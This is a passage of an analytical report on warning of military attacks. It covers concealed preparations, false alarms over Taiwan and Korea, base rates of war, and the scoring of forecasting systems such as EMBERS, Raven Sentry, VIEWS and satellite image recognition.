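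### Why some preparations stay invisible

| Attack | Force | What had to move | Cover | Public warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karabakh, September 2023 | Artillery and armoured units | Heavy equipment, by road to the line of contact | Official denials | About two weeks |
| Gaza, October 2023 | Up to 3,000 fighters, most on foot or in light vehicles | Almost nothing; they lived beside the barrier | Yearly exercises, protests at the fence | None |
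| Kursk, August 2024 | Parts of several brigades | Units already at war, within Ukraine | Defence of Sumy | None |
| Bomber bases, June 2025 | 117 drones | A few lorries, over thousands of kilometres | Commercial freight | None |

The size of a force matters most for warning when the force has to travel. Karabakh and Kursk both involved armoured vehicles, but Azerbaijan's had to leave their garrisons for a usually quiet front, while Ukraine's joined constant traffic. Distance alone does not make an attack visible, since some of the drones used against the Russian bomber bases travelled thousands of kilometres unnoticed as freight.

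These conditions lower the likelihood ratio of a visible signal. A small force, or one already in place, makes the signal less likely when an attack is coming. Civilian cover and routine military activity make it common when no attack is coming. Hamas's exercises were visible but happened every year, and the lorries left almost no signal.

The absence of public signs is therefore good evidence against a large invasion but almost no evidence against a small raid. Russia could not have assembled more than 100 battalion groups around Ukraine unnoticed, so a quiet border in early 2021 would have been reassuring about a full invasion. A quiet border in Gaza or Sumy gave little reassurance about a raid by a few thousand people.

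The same conditions limit what a hidden force can do. The drones could strike only once, before Russia began checking lorries. Hamas's fighters held Israeli villages for hours or days. Ukraine had to send many more troops, in full view, to hold its part of Kursk, and it lost Sudzha in March 2025. An attacker who wants to occupy a large territory against a capable army must usually bring up supplies and reserves that others can see, before the attack or soon after.

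## Alarms that no war followed

Between 2021 and 2026 observers warned repeatedly of war over Taiwan and, for a time, in Korea. By December 2026 war had not broken out in either place. The Taiwan alarms rested mainly on ships and aircraft that anyone could count, while the Korean alarm rested on one ruler's public statements.

### Counting aircraft around Taiwan

China claims Taiwan, a self-governing island of 23 million people, and has never ruled out taking it by force. Since 2020 Taiwan's defence ministry has published how many Chinese military aircraft it detected near the island each day, and it now counts warships and coast guard vessels too. It reports separately the aircraft that cross the median line, an informal boundary down the middle of the Taiwan Strait, and those that enter the air defence identification zone (ADIZ). The zone is a buffer of international airspace in which Taiwan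 expects aircraft to identify themselves. In practice Taiwan enforces it only east and south of the median line, according to Su and Lu, in *Why Does China Intrude Into Taiwan's Air Defense Identification Zone?*

The Taipei Times (2026) reported ruling-party figures showing that Chinese flights rose from 380 in 2020 to 960 in 2021, 1,738 in 2022 and 4,734 in 2023. Most of that last jump is probably not real, because the party seems to have switched in 2023 to counting every aircraft that Taiwan detected. Jamestown Foundation's *Military Implications of PLA Aircraft Incursions in Taiwan's Airspace 2024*, which counts only aircraft that crossed the median line, gives 1,732 for 2022 and 1,703 for 2023.

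The main surge came later. Jamestown reports a total of 3,070 for 2024, and Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026) report a record 3,764 for 2025 in *Tracking China's Increased Military Activities in the Indo-Pacific in 2025*. They date the surge to May 2024, when Lai Ching-te, whom Beijing distrusts as pro-independence, became Taiwan's president. The monthly average from then until the end of 2025 was 319, more than double the earlier average.

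As routine flights increase, a busy day becomes weaker evidence of a coming attack. In 2021 an average of about 2.6 aircraft a day crossed the line, so a day with 30 was more than eleven times the average. In 2025 the average was 10.3, so a day with 30 was less than three times that. A real attack would still begin with many aircraft in the air, but such days had become common without an attack, which pushes the likelihood ratio towards 1. Ben Lewis, who runs a database of Chinese military flights, told Su and Lu that the incursions had "muddied the waters" about what preparation for a blockade or invasion would look like. Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Pacific, said in February 2025 that the "fig leaf of an exercise" could soon hide the warning of a real operation, as the Taipei Times (2025) reported.

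Chinese military flights around Taiwan fell by half in 2026. Connell (2026), in *Strait Snapshot, October 2026 Update*, counts 2,264 from January to October, against 4,569 in the same months of 2025. In the thirteen days from 27 February, Taiwan saw only two Chinese aircraft, both on 6 March. The lull also caused alarm. Drew Thompson, a former American defence official, said that nobody understood China's intentions and that "uncertainty increases risk", according to AP's *What to know about the falloff in China's military flights around Taiwan* (2026). *China's air force has gone quiet around Taiwan* (2026), from the Australian defence institute ASPI, linked the halt in time to the American and Israeli attack on Iran, but the halt began a day before the attack and the Chinese navy carried on as usual. Connell and Walberg (2026), in *Strait Snapshot, March 2026 Update*, point to the annual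 session of China's legislature and the dismissal of two of its most senior military leaders in January.

If observers treat both a rise and a halt in Chinese military flights near Taiwan as warnings, they need other evidence to judge whether an attack is near. In 2026 the flights varied mostly with scheduled events and the weather. They thinned out while Xi Jinping was in Washington in September, and stopped for a typhoon in October and on Taiwan's election day in November. Connell (2026) reports in *Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update* that the year's busiest day, 2 November, brought 49 aircraft although Taiwan announced no Chinese patrol. Raising the alarm whenever the daily count passed 40 would have produced two false alarms in eleven months, on 12 February and 2 November.

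### Exercises, ferries and fishing boats

China has held six large exercises around Taiwan since August 2022. The table draws mostly on Lin and colleagues, but its first two rows come from Mastro's essay on the 2022 exercise and the Takshashila Institution's *Sounding the Bugle* (2026).

| Exercise | What came before it | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, speaker of the US House of Representatives, visits Taiwan | Dozens of missiles, 100 aircraft |
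| April 2023, Joint Sword | Taiwan's president meets Pelosi's successor in the United States | Three days of drills around the island |
| May 2024, Joint Sword-2024A | Lai's inauguration | 46 warships over two days |
| October 2024, Joint Sword-2024B | Lai's National Day speech | 153 aircraft |
| April 2025, Strait Thunder-2025A | Lai calls China a hostile foreign force | 135 aircraft over two days |
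| December 2025, Justice Mission-2025 | Washington approves $11.1 billion in arms sales | Disruption to 857 international flights; 27 rockets land in waters north of Taiwan |

Each exercise followed a political event that had angered Beijing, so newspaper readers could often guess that one was coming, though they were sometimes wrong. The letter A in Strait Thunder-2025A led many people to expect a second round after Lai's speech in October 2025, but none came. An exercise with a political trigger can also improve an army's ability to fight, whether or not its leaders ever decide to use it. Mastro argued in *China's Huge Exercises Around Taiwan Were a Rehearsal, Not a Signal* that the 2022 drills were practice for war, and Paparo also used the word "rehearsal" in 2025.

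China's navy has landing ships for only about 20,000 troops in a first wave, while experts think an invasion would take at least 300,000, according to Baird Maritime's *China's "shadow navy" rehearses for Taiwan invasion*, which carries a Reuters investigation. Civilian ships would have to carry many of the rest. Reuters tracked more than 100 of these ships for about a year, and followed 12 ferries and cargo ships to a beach in Guangdong province in August 2025. Satellite images showed cargo ships unloading vehicles straight onto the sand, and Reuters counted at least 330 vehicles on or near the beach.

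The drills take place every summer and have grown quickly. Paparo told a conference that one brigade took part in 2021, six in 2022 and 42 in 2024, according to Defense One (2025). Dahm (2024), in *Beyond Chinese Ferry Tales*, judged from the 2023 drills that China still had a limited ability to use civilian ships in a major assault. Wang, Bernardo and colleagues (2026), in *Everything Everywhere All At Once*, found that the August 2025 exercise combined scale and realism in ways they had not seen before. An unnamed Taiwanese defence official told Reuters that civilian ships would be easy targets for shoulder-fired missiles, and suggested that China might publicise the drills to demoralise the island. This evidence concerns China's capability and doesn't indicate when it might attack. Because the landings recur each August, seeing them again should hardly change an estimate of the chance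 of war.

Massed Chinese fishing boats were a new warning sign. The Maritime Executive's *Chinese Fishing Boats Assemble in Vast Formation Near Taiwan* (2026) reports that about 1,700 boats formed two L-shaped lines off Ningbo, a port on the East China Sea, between 23 and 25 December 2025. AFP's *Thousands of Chinese boats mass at sea, raising questions* (2026) puts the number at about 2,000 and reports a second formation of about 1,000 on 11 January. In December the boats held their positions for about 30 hours, some only 500 metres apart. In Leslie and Panella's *Chinese Fishing Boats Have Been Making Some Unusual Moves Lately* (2026), Andrew Erickson, a specialist at the US Naval War College, says that nobody could reconcile this with normal fishing.

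Erickson thought the most likely explanation was an exercise by China's maritime militia, fishing crews whom the state trains to support its navy. He added in *Honored to be Quoted in New York Times* (2026) that the target might have been Japan, whose prime minister had angered Beijing in November with remarks about defending Taiwan. Observers found the boats through their AIS broadcasts, which the crews could have switched off, so whoever organised the gathering did not try hard to hide it. A line of boats could help enforce a blockade, but neither formation led to one.

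### Signs that an exercise would lack

In *How We Would Know When China Is Preparing to Invade Taiwan* (2022), John Culver, a retired CIA analyst, listed steps that China could hardly avoid before an invasion and would rarely take for an exercise. The table gives the main ones.

| Time before the attack | Expected sign |
|---|---|
| At least a year | A surge in production of missiles and large rockets |
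| Six to twelve months | A halt to discharging soldiers at the end of their service |
| Three to six months | A halt to most regular training, and maintenance of nearly all major equipment |
| Three to four months | A national mobilisation order, after which provinces commandeer ships, trains and lorries |
| No date given | Capital controls, stockpiles of medicine, public blood drives, field hospitals near ports |

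Culver was answering claims that China might attack as soon as 2024. He argued that if that were true, the early steps would already be under way, and that they were not. The year passed without an attack, so his forecast, which he based on the absence of signs, was correct.

Some signs on the list have appeared without a war. China stopped discharging soldiers in 2007 while pressuring Taiwan before an election. ASPI's *The Taiwan scenarios 2*, based on a wargame, calls field hospitals, fuel convoys and engineers moving to the ports perhaps the clearest sign of an invasion, but Russia had a field hospital near Ukraine in the spring of 2021 and did not invade then. A national mobilisation order is much stronger evidence, because China has not issued one since its war with Vietnam in 1979, but this also means nobody can check how long before an attack it would come. Timothy Heath, a RAND researcher,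 told a congressional commission that preparations would involve the whole country but that the timing would "likely be very difficult to predict", according to The Washington Times (2024).

China could also act without invading. ASPI's wargame included a quarantine, in which the coast guard stops ships on a legal pretext and its vessels gather off Taiwan's southern ports under cover of an exercise. A quarantine would require few of Culver's steps. Taiwan's monthly count of Chinese government ships, most of them coast guard, was at most 46 from January to May 2026, reached 165 in October and fell to 79 in November. Someone tracking only aircraft would have thought that Chinese pressure had halved.

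### Kim Jong Un's words

On 11 January 2024 two Americans with long experience of North Korea, the former State Department official Robert Carlin and the nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker, warned in *Is Kim Jong Un Preparing for War?* that Kim had decided on war. Carlin and Hecker (2024) called the situation more dangerous than at any time since early June 1950, a few weeks before Kim's grandfather invaded the South. They did not know "when or how" Kim would attack.

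Carlin and Hecker thought that for about thirty years North Korea had chiefly wanted normal relations with the United States, as a counterweight to China and Russia. The National Interest's *Is North Korea Preparing to Start A War?* summarises this part of their case. In their view, Kim gave up on normal relations after his summit with Trump in Hanoi failed in 2019. From the beginning of 2023, North Korean media carried themes of war preparation that Carlin and Hecker did not consider the usual bluster.

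Other evidence seemed to support them. RAND's *Responding to North Korean 2024 War Threats* (2024) reports that South Korean intelligence warned in late 2023 of unexpected provocations in the coming year. According to DW's *Is North Korea preparing for war in 2024?* (2024), Kim abandoned the goal of peaceful reunification at the end of December, described the two Koreas as belligerents at war and promised an "exponential" growth in his nuclear arsenal. The Cipher Brief's *Decoding Kim Jong Un* also cites an intercontinental missile test that month and Kim's readiness to use nuclear weapons first if he felt threatened.

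The replies came quickly. Denny Roy, writing for the Lowy Institute, an Australian research body, found the case "unconvincing". Cronin, in *Is North Korea Getting Ready for War?*, argued that Kim had no plausible way to win, however many missiles he tested. His argument relies on what a sensible leader would do, and the same reasoning had misled many experts about Putin two years earlier. An analysis from the Swedish institute ISDP (2024) treated the North's military displays as tools of deterrence, coercion and control at home.

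ISDP's list points to the main weakness in the argument. A ruler who has decided to attack may talk of war, but so may one who wants to deter an enemy, frighten a neighbour or justify hardship at home. North Korea has often had those other reasons, so the speeches had a likelihood ratio not far above 1. The precedent that Carlin and Hecker chose also weakens their case, because the North was publicly proposing elections for the whole of Korea less than three weeks before it invaded in June 1950. Physical evidence also suggested that no attack was coming. North Korea was shipping large numbers of artillery shells to Russia, and an army that expects to fight soon normally keeps its ammunition.

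Nearly three years later, the predicted war had not happened. In October 2024 North Korea blew up road and rail links to the South, which fits a desire to cut itself off from the South at least as well as a plan to invade. Around the same time, it sent thousands of soldiers to fight for Russia in the Kursk region.

Carlin and Hecker gave no deadline, so by the definition used for the other cases they did not raise a false alarm. Their claim has still lost credibility with time. Suppose a reader in January 2024 gave a 30% chance that Kim had decided on war, and thought that a leader who had decided would attack within three years 70% of the time. Both numbers are invented. After three years without an attack:

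P(he had decided | no attack) = (0.30 × 0.30) / (0.30 × 0.30 + 0.70 × 1) = 0.09 / 0.79 ≈ 11%

### How often disputes end in war

A forecaster facing a new build-up needs a base rate, and the Correlates of War Project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)*, an academic data set covering 1816 to 2014, can supply a rough one. It defines a dispute as a case in which one state threatens, displays or uses force short of war and explicitly directs it at another state's government, forces, property or territory.

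Gibler, Miller and Little, in *Gibler-Miller-Little (GML) MID Data*, argue that 373 of the disputes in an earlier version, almost 15%, do not meet the project's own rules. Their percentage implies that the version contained roughly 2,500 disputes. The project's separate list of wars between states has 95 for the years 1816 to 2007. Dividing one by the other gives an approximate share:

95 / 2,500 ≈ 4%

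Removing the doubtful disputes raises the share only to about 4.5%. Putting 4% in place of the 5% in the invented tanker example lowers the chance of attack from 19% to 16%:

P(war | tankers) = (0.90 × 0.04) / (0.90 × 0.04 + 0.20 × 0.96) = 0.036 / 0.228 ≈ 16%

The 4% figure is probably too low for a large build-up. The disputes include minor incidents, such as a navy seizing a foreign fishing boat, and an army of 100,000 on a border is far more serious than most of them. The project also counts a conflict as a war only if at least 1,000 people die in battle. The American raid on Caracas killed far fewer, so it would not count as a war, though it was the kind of attack that Venezuelans wanted warning of.

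*Force without War* (Blechman and Kaplan, 1978) covers 215 occasions between the Second World War and 1975, about seven a year, when the United States used its forces for political effect. The book includes only occasions short of war, so it cannot be used to estimate how often a show of force leads to war. But the United States fought only two major wars in that period, in Korea and Vietnam. Even if a show of force had come before both, only about 1% of such episodes would have ended in a major war. The Stimson Center's *Military Coercion and US Foreign Policy* continues the work, covering more than 100 incidents from 1991 to 2018.

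The three figures, 1%, 4% and whatever a forecaster would guess for an army on a border, differ because they refer to different sets of events. Anyone who quotes a base rate should therefore say which events are in the numerator and the denominator. A short local record is no substitute for a base rate. Applying Laplace's rule to six Chinese exercises and no invasion gives a one in eight chance that the next exercise will end in an invasion. That is far too high, because the rule starts by assuming that an invasion is as likely as a peaceful end.

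### Warnings that prevent the attack

A warning may deter an attack, because the target may move its forces or find allies and the attacker loses surprise. The warning then counts as a false alarm, even though it helped prevent the attack.

Publishing warnings can greatly lower a forecaster's measured precision if it leads the enemy to call off attacks. Suppose a forecaster issues ten warnings and the enemy is planning to attack in five of those cases, but abandons two of the plans because the warnings were published. Measured precision is then 30%, even though the forecaster was right about the enemy's plans half the time.

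A warning that prevented an attack is hard to distinguish from one that was wrong. In the spring of 1973 Israel put its army on alert because of reports that Egypt would attack in May. No attack came, and historians still disagree about whether Egypt's president had meant to launch one. When a predicted war doesn't happen, forecasters can claim that their warning prevented it, but the claim deserves belief only if documents or officials later confirm that a plan existed. Publicizing a warning doesn't always prevent an attack either, since Russia invaded Ukraine after Washington had spent months publicly describing Russia's preparations.

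### Warnings without a date

A warning without a deadline can never be shown to be a false alarm, because the attack could still come. Some warnings do come with a date, but the date is not a forecast. American officers have said that Xi ordered China's forces to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, and commentators often treat that as the expected year of a war. An order to be ready is not a decision to attack, and Culver noted that the officers gave no basis for the claim.

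Some forecasts do better by being specific enough to check. Janes' *China very likely to balance coercive rhetoric against Taiwan with positive messaging* (31 March 2026) asked whether China would invade within six to twelve months. It listed the signs its analysts would look for, including calls to remove Taiwan's government and claims that Chinese citizens there needed protection. Readers will be able to check the answer by the end of March 2027. Metaculus' *What will be the highest # of PLA aircraft in Taiwan's ADIZ* covered July and August 2026. Seven forecasters gave a combined answer of 27.4 aircraft, and the true figure was 26. Predicting routine activity this well is useful because forecasters have to know what is normal before they can call something abnormal.

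If a warning gives no time period, an outsider can judge it over several periods and report all the results. Carlin and Hecker's warning would then be wrong at both one year and two years.

### What repeated alarms cost

Whether a false alarm matters depends on what people do about it. The usual rule for deciding whether to take a precaution compares its cost, C, with the loss it would prevent if the attack came, L. The precaution is worthwhile when the probability of attack, p, satisfies:

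p > C / L

If sending embassy families home costs 1% of the loss it would prevent, it makes sense at any probability above 1%. The 16% chance in the tanker example is enough to justify it, even with five false alarms for each real one. If calling up an army's reserves costs 30% of the loss it would prevent, 16% is not enough. The same warning can therefore justify one measure and not another, so a single public verdict of "war is coming" or "no war is coming" is a poor guide to either decision.

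This calculation treats each alarm separately, but people remember earlier ones. If half the people who should act on a warning no longer do, it prevents only half the loss, and the threshold for a general alert doubles. Israel suffered from this in October 1973, when its leaders were more confident that Egypt would not attack because the alarm in May had passed without war. In South Korea, according to ISDP, assessments almost always rate war as highly possible, so another one gives the public no reason to act. Flight trackers had the same problem in June 2026, when tankers over the Gulf set off several alarms in a month.

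University of Navarra's *The permanent fog* argues that Beijing wants to make practice blockades so frequent that the world stops noticing. Meanwhile, Taiwan wears out aircraft and pilots by sending them up to meet Chinese patrols, and shipping companies pay more for insurance. According to the newsletter INTREP360, Trump said he was "not worried" by the December 2025 exercise because China had been holding naval exercises for 20 years. He was right that no attack was coming, but the same reasoning would have seemed equally convincing just before a real attack.

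Missing an attack usually does far more harm than a false alarm, as Israel found on 7 October 2023, after its officers had grown used to Hamas's exercises. This favours taking small precautions even on weak evidence, such as moving bombers into shelters or checking that reserves can be reached. A government can repeat these many times without having to convince the public that war is near.

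## Automated warning systems: EMBERS, Raven Sentry and image recognition

Few of the people who warned of war over Iran, Taiwan or Korea recorded their false alarms. Software that issues warnings in a fixed format is easier to score, because an outsider can compare every warning with what happened next. The best-documented test is the Open Source Indicators programme, which IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran from April 2012 to April 2015. It paid research teams to build systems to find signs of coming events in public data such as news, web searches and social media. The events included protests, election results and disease outbreaks, according to IARPA's *Open Source Indicators (OSI)*.

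### How EMBERS forecast protests

A group led by Virginia Tech built EMBERS under an IARPA contract worth more than $15 million, and won the programme's forecasting tournament in March 2014, according to Virginia Tech's *EMBERS*. From November 2012 the system covered ten Latin American countries around the clock. It emailed its forecasts to IARPA without a human approving them first. Each forecast gave a date, a city, the group expected to protest, its grievance and a probability.

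According to *'Beating the news' with EMBERS* (Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues, 2014), the software identified the language of each message and worked out which place and date the writer meant, so "tomorrow" in a post about a union meeting became 15 January 2013. Only about 5% of tweets carried map coordinates, so for the rest the software looked for place names in the text and in the user's profile. Five models then searched the processed data.

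| Model | What it looked for |
|---|---|
| Planned protest | Calls to protest on a future date, in news, blogs, tweets and Facebook event pages |
| Volume | Daily counts of protest-related words, combined with exchange rates, event databases and use of Tor, a network that hides its users' identity |
| Dynamic query expansion | New words spreading on Twitter in messages about protest |
| Cascades | Chains of Twitter users taking up the same topic soon after one another |
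| Baseline | Kinds of protest that had happened at least twice in the past three months |

Dynamic query expansion could pick up grievances that nobody had thought to list. In 2014 it found that Venezuelans were protesting about a shortage of toilet paper, as Muthiah, Butler and colleagues report in *EMBERS at 4 years* (2016).

A fusion step combined the output of the five models. It removed duplicates, filled in missing details with the most likely values based on past protests, and sometimes replaced an improbable city with a likelier one nearby. It also estimated each alert's accuracy and suppressed those below a threshold. With a higher threshold, analysts received fewer and better alerts, but the system missed more protests. Analysts differed on whether they wanted a long list to sift or a short one they could trust.

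### What the scores measured

MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, evaluated the forecasts. Each month its analysts compiled a list of protests from newspapers, and the scoring method paired each alert with at most one protest. A pair could earn one point each for the date, the place, the type of protest and the group protesting, for a quality score out of four. The table gives the results from Muthiah and colleagues, with IARPA's targets in brackets.

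| Measure | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.59 (0.50) | 0.94 (0.65) | 0.87 (0.80) |
| Recall | 0.80 (0.50) | 0.65 (0.65) | 0.79 (0.80) |
| Mean lead time in days | 3.89 (1) | 7.54 (3) | 9.76 (7) |
| Mean quality score | 2.57 (3.0) | 3.1 (3.25) | 3.4 (3.5) |

At month 24, 94 of every 100 alerts matched a protest. Because each alert could match only one, the recall figure shows how many protests MITRE had listed for every 100 alerts:

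94 / 0.65 ≈ 145

EMBERS therefore issued no alert for about 51 of those 145 protests. A year earlier it had caught a larger share of the protests but raised far more false alarms.

The matching rule was generous. Under the looser version, an alert could count as a hit if it named the right country and a date within seven days of a protest. The stricter version also required a location within 300 kilometres of the protest. Newspapers in the ten countries reported hundreds of protests a month, so even an inaccurate alert had a good chance of matching one in a country like Brazil. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore compared EMBERS with a simple model that assumed protests would continue at the rate of the past three months. EMBERS scored about 0.4 quality points higher under the looser rule and 1.0 higher under the stricter one. In a fairly normal month, such as November 2013, the two did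 about equally well.

The lead times are also slightly overstated, because they run from the alert to the first newspaper report. An alert issued after a protest had begun could still have a day of lead time if newspapers had not yet covered the protest.

### Why protests are easier to forecast than wars

People who organise a protest want a crowd, so they announce the date and place, sometimes weeks ahead. This is one reason lead time was the easiest target for EMBERS to meet, which surprised its team. During the mass protests in Brazil in June 2013, about 68% of its alerts came from the planned protest model. Commanders planning an attack have reason to hide these details. Hamas issued the first orders for its October 2023 attack only hours before it began, and American planners sent decoy bombers across the Pacific before the strikes on Iran in June 2025.

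The number of events also matters. Ramakrishnan and colleagues thought Latin America suited the project partly because its many protests gave the software enough examples to learn from. The baseline model needed only three months of records to find patterns, but there would usually be no invasions in a three-month period. When events are frequent, researchers can also tell quickly whether a change to the software has made the forecasts better or worse, which could take years with a system that forecasts invasions.

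EMBERS forecast the peak of the Brazilian protests of June 2013 but missed their start, which followed a rise in bus fares. Muthiah and colleagues class such protests as spontaneous. The grievance is visible, but it is hard to tell which incident will bring people onto the streets. Observers of a long military build-up face a similar problem, because they know what the dispute is about but not what will trigger an attack.

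Other misses happened because the software failed to read dates. In Mexico, EMBERS forecast a nationwide protest for 1 December 2014 over the disappearance of 43 students, but not its size or the cities where people would gather, because Twitter users were writing the date as "#1Dmx", which the software did not recognise. In March 2015 it caught the beginning of protests against Brazil's president but missed their growth to about a million people. The team had recently replaced the component that read dates and had adapted the new one to Portuguese by translating its Spanish rules. The translated rules worked badly, so the planned protest model missed announcements that anyone who read Portuguese could have understood. An analyst receiving the email alerts therefore had no easy way to know whether a lack of them meant a quiet country or a faulty component.

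### Raven Sentry in Afghanistan

Raven Sentry was an attempt to forecast armed attacks. American officers and civilian engineers began developing it in 2019, when the withdrawal from Afghanistan was depriving the coalition of the informants and surveillance aircraft that had warned of insurgent assaults on district and provincial government centres. The fullest account is *Raven Sentry* by Spahr (2024), who took part in the project and was chief of staff of the coalition's intelligence directorate until July 2020.

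The team used only unclassified data, so that engineers without security clearance could work on the software and Afghan forces could see the results. It took past attacks from three databases that relied heavily on press reports, so the software learned mainly from attacks big enough for the press to notice. The team then looked for warning signs in commercial satellite images and social media posts from the several weeks before each attack. Once trained, the software monitored 17 commercial sources of geographical data along with news and social media. Warning signs included movement along old infiltration routes, unusual activity around certain mosques and markets that closed early. The software also adjusted the risk for conditions, because attacks were more likely in dry weather, above about 4°C and when the moon was less than 30% lit. It usually issued a warning only when several anomalies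 coincided. Satellite images proved more useful than social media posts, which were uneven in quality and often imprecise.

Insurgent attacks in Afghanistan suited software prediction better than most military attacks do, because they were frequent and repetitive. Some happened in the same places and season, and with the same weapons, as attacks on Soviet forces in the 1980s.

In October 2020 the analysts judged that Raven Sentry had reached about 70% accuracy, and it began running full-time. Spahr does not define accuracy. It could mean the share of warnings that came true, the share of attacks that the system predicted, or the share of all its predictions, including those of no attack, that were right. By the last measure, 70% would be a poor result. If insurgents attacked 5% of the monitored places in a given week (an invented figure), software that never issued a warning would be 95%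 accurate.

During testing in five violent provinces, the system responded to more than 41 insurgent attacks, in most cases over 48 hours ahead. This suggests that it could detect real signs of an attack. But Spahr doesn't give the number of false alarms or the total number of attacks, so readers can't calculate the system's precision or recall. He also doesn't mention an outside scorer like MITRE.

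The designers compared the system to cancer screening and accepted some false alarms to miss fewer attacks. That was reasonable because analysts treated each warning as a hint about where to look. They compared it with other intelligence, including secret sources, and helped commanders decide where to send surveillance aircraft. One forecast covered the provincial centre in Jalalabad from 1 to 12 July. A 12-day window helps commanders allocate aircraft, but it is much less useful to a garrison, which cannot stay on full alert for that long.

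The end of the war in August 2021 stopped Raven Sentry after less than a year of full-time use. Spahr warns that enemies will learn to trick such systems, and recalls that Iraqi insurgents burned tyres to obscure the view from American aircraft. The project ended too soon for anyone to learn how the Taliban would have adapted to it.

### Forecasting wars that have not started

Academic forecasters have worked mostly on armed conflict within countries. VIEWS, a joint project of the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University, publishes monthly forecasts of deaths in conflicts involving a state, one to 36 months ahead, according to PRIO's *VIEWS*. Hegre (2020) found that the project's published forecasts for July 2018 to December 2019 compared well with earlier tests. For 2020 to 2022, the system predicted nearly constant conflict in Nigeria, Somalia and the Democratic Republic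 of Congo, which regular newspaper readers might also have predicted.

Such forecasts do well largely because fighting tends to continue or return. Mueller and Rauh (2021), in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, studied monthly data with 2,112 outbreaks, counting any return of conflict deaths after a peaceful spell as an outbreak. Almost 90% of outbreaks came within two years of the last conflict. The risk of a new outbreak was close to 40% just after fighting stopped, about 0.5% after two years of peace and about 0.2% after ten.

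Mueller and Rauh call forecasting war in long-peaceful countries the hard problem. They trained software on more than four million newspaper articles and found that it could identify some of these cases. Part of the signal was a drop in newspaper coverage of subjects such as trade and business before violence broke out. Commodity prices, which economists have used to explain why wars start, did not forecast them well.

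Even a good model produces mostly false alarms when the event is rare. VoxEU's *Why we fail to prevent civil wars* describes one that used news topics and existing low-level fighting to forecast civil wars a year ahead. It caught almost 90% of outbreaks and raised a false alarm in 20% of the other cases. The invented tanker signal had the same two rates, and a precision of 19% when 5% of build-ups ended in attack. Civil wars begin in only about 2% of cases:

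precision = (0.90 × 0.02) / (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.20 × 0.98) = 0.018 / 0.214 ≈ 8%

About eleven of every twelve warnings would be false alarms. If the model had the same error rates in countries that had just stopped fighting, where the risk is 40%, its precision would be 75%. A forecaster can therefore report high precision just by testing on places with recent wars.

The choice of score can also make a model look better than it is. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) tested forecasts up to 36 months ahead. Its model ranked a place that went on to have conflict above one that did not 93% of the time. But its average precision, which shows how many of the places at the top of the ranking saw conflict, was only 0.27, and the best combination of VIEWS models was marginally better. The Brier score can make a model look worse than it is, because it rewards caution. In *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting*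 (2025), VIEWS and a newer model clearly beat a forecast of "no change" on most measures, but "no change" remained competitive on the Brier score.

Forecasts also tend to spread out around past fighting. For the Kenya–Somalia border in the first half of 2023, VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 map squares, but only seven squares had that many, according to *The geometry of conflict* (2026). At most 37% of those 19 predictions were therefore correct. ShapeFinder, a newer model, predicted more than seven deaths in only eight squares.

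A review by Anticipation Hub (2022), which works on humanitarian aid ahead of disasters, lists poor performance on new conflicts among the main weaknesses of these models. It recommends training the models to predict changes, such as an outbreak or a sharp escalation. Invasions of one state by another are even rarer than civil wars, so a model would have fewer examples to learn from.

### Finding aircraft in satellite images

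Image recognition has the narrower task of finding objects such as aircraft, ships or vehicles in pictures. Engineers train a model on pictures in which people have marked these objects, and the model then marks similar shapes in new pictures. An analyst can combine the model's counts with ADS-B and AIS tracks to decide where to look next. Before the war with Iran, for instance, the Chinese firm MizarVision followed an American patrol aircraft from Bahrain towards the part of the Arabian Sea where the carrier Abraham Lincoln was probably sailing, according to NDTV's *China's Eyes In Space Exposed US War Machine*.

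According to Asia Times, MizarVision published AI-labelled pictures of the F-22s and radar aircraft, along with the positions of American carriers, on 26 February 2026, 48 hours before the first strikes. Pekingnology, a newsletter about China, noted at the time that Israeli newspapers had picked up the F-22 images before the war. The labels seem to have been accurate. *China’s high quality commercial satellites images upend the space-based intelligence balance* (Aris, 2026) reports that the trade magazine Aviation Week confirmed the contents of one picture from Prince Sultan Air Base.

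These images were evidence that the United States was ready to attack, but people tracking flights had been publishing such evidence since 17 February. The images gave no probability or date for an attack. It is also hard to say what AI contributed, since a person can count 11 F-22s on an airfield without help. Software has a bigger advantage when it scans hundreds of sites at once, because it might find a build-up that nobody was looking for. The build-up around Iran was already on the front pages.

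The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces* (2026) reports that MizarVision says it tracked the American escalation against Venezuela "months in advance". Newspaper readers could also have followed that escalation, and analysts told the Inquirer that the raid on Caracas seems to have caught Beijing off guard. Another firm, Jing'an Technology, said that within a few days it had located more than 100 American warships and recorded over 100,000 military movements. It also released, and later deleted, what it called a recording of radio communications between two B-2 bombers. American officials doubted that Chinese firms could intercept such communications.

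MizarVision's most ambitious analysis was a retrospective report, published in April, on the KC-135 and KC-46 tankers that had refuelled American aircraft during the war (Alexandrova, 2026). Bombers rarely broadcast their position, so the company plotted the tankers and tried to match them with strikes and with known or suspected bomber movements. Wang, who describes this method in *How a Chinese company said it used AI*, could not establish what part AI had played.

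An analyst who already knows where the bombs fell can look for tanker flights that match the strike, and during an air campaign some will usually match by chance. To show that its method gives warning, MizarVision would need to state in advance which tanker patterns indicate a strike, apply that rule to new flights and count the errors. ItaMilRadar's *B-2 Spirits Strike Iran in Long-Range Mission from Whiteman AFB* (2026) was a faster reconstruction, but when it identified four bombers and at least 13 tankers on 1 March, the bombers were already flying home.

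Labelled images may be more useful to someone choosing targets than to someone expecting an attack. Officials at the US Defense Intelligence Agency judged that Iran's Revolutionary Guards were using MizarVision's data to plan missile and drone attacks, according to Defence Industry Europe's *MizarVision publishes AI-processed satellite imagery of U.S. military assets*. The French research institute Ifri (2026) says only that the images may have contributed. It adds that the Guards had reportedly acquired a Chinese satellite with a resolution of about 50 centimetres, so they may not have needed MizarVision's images.

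### Forged satellite images

Many forged satellite images also circulated during the Iran war. AI tools let anyone add smoke or rubble to a real Google Earth picture. Suppliers were restricting access to their images (GIJN, *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War*, 2026), so few genuine pictures were available to contradict the fakes. The examples in the table come from DW's *Fact check* (2026), AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* and Islam's *Image claiming U.S. struck painted fighter jets at an Iranian base*.

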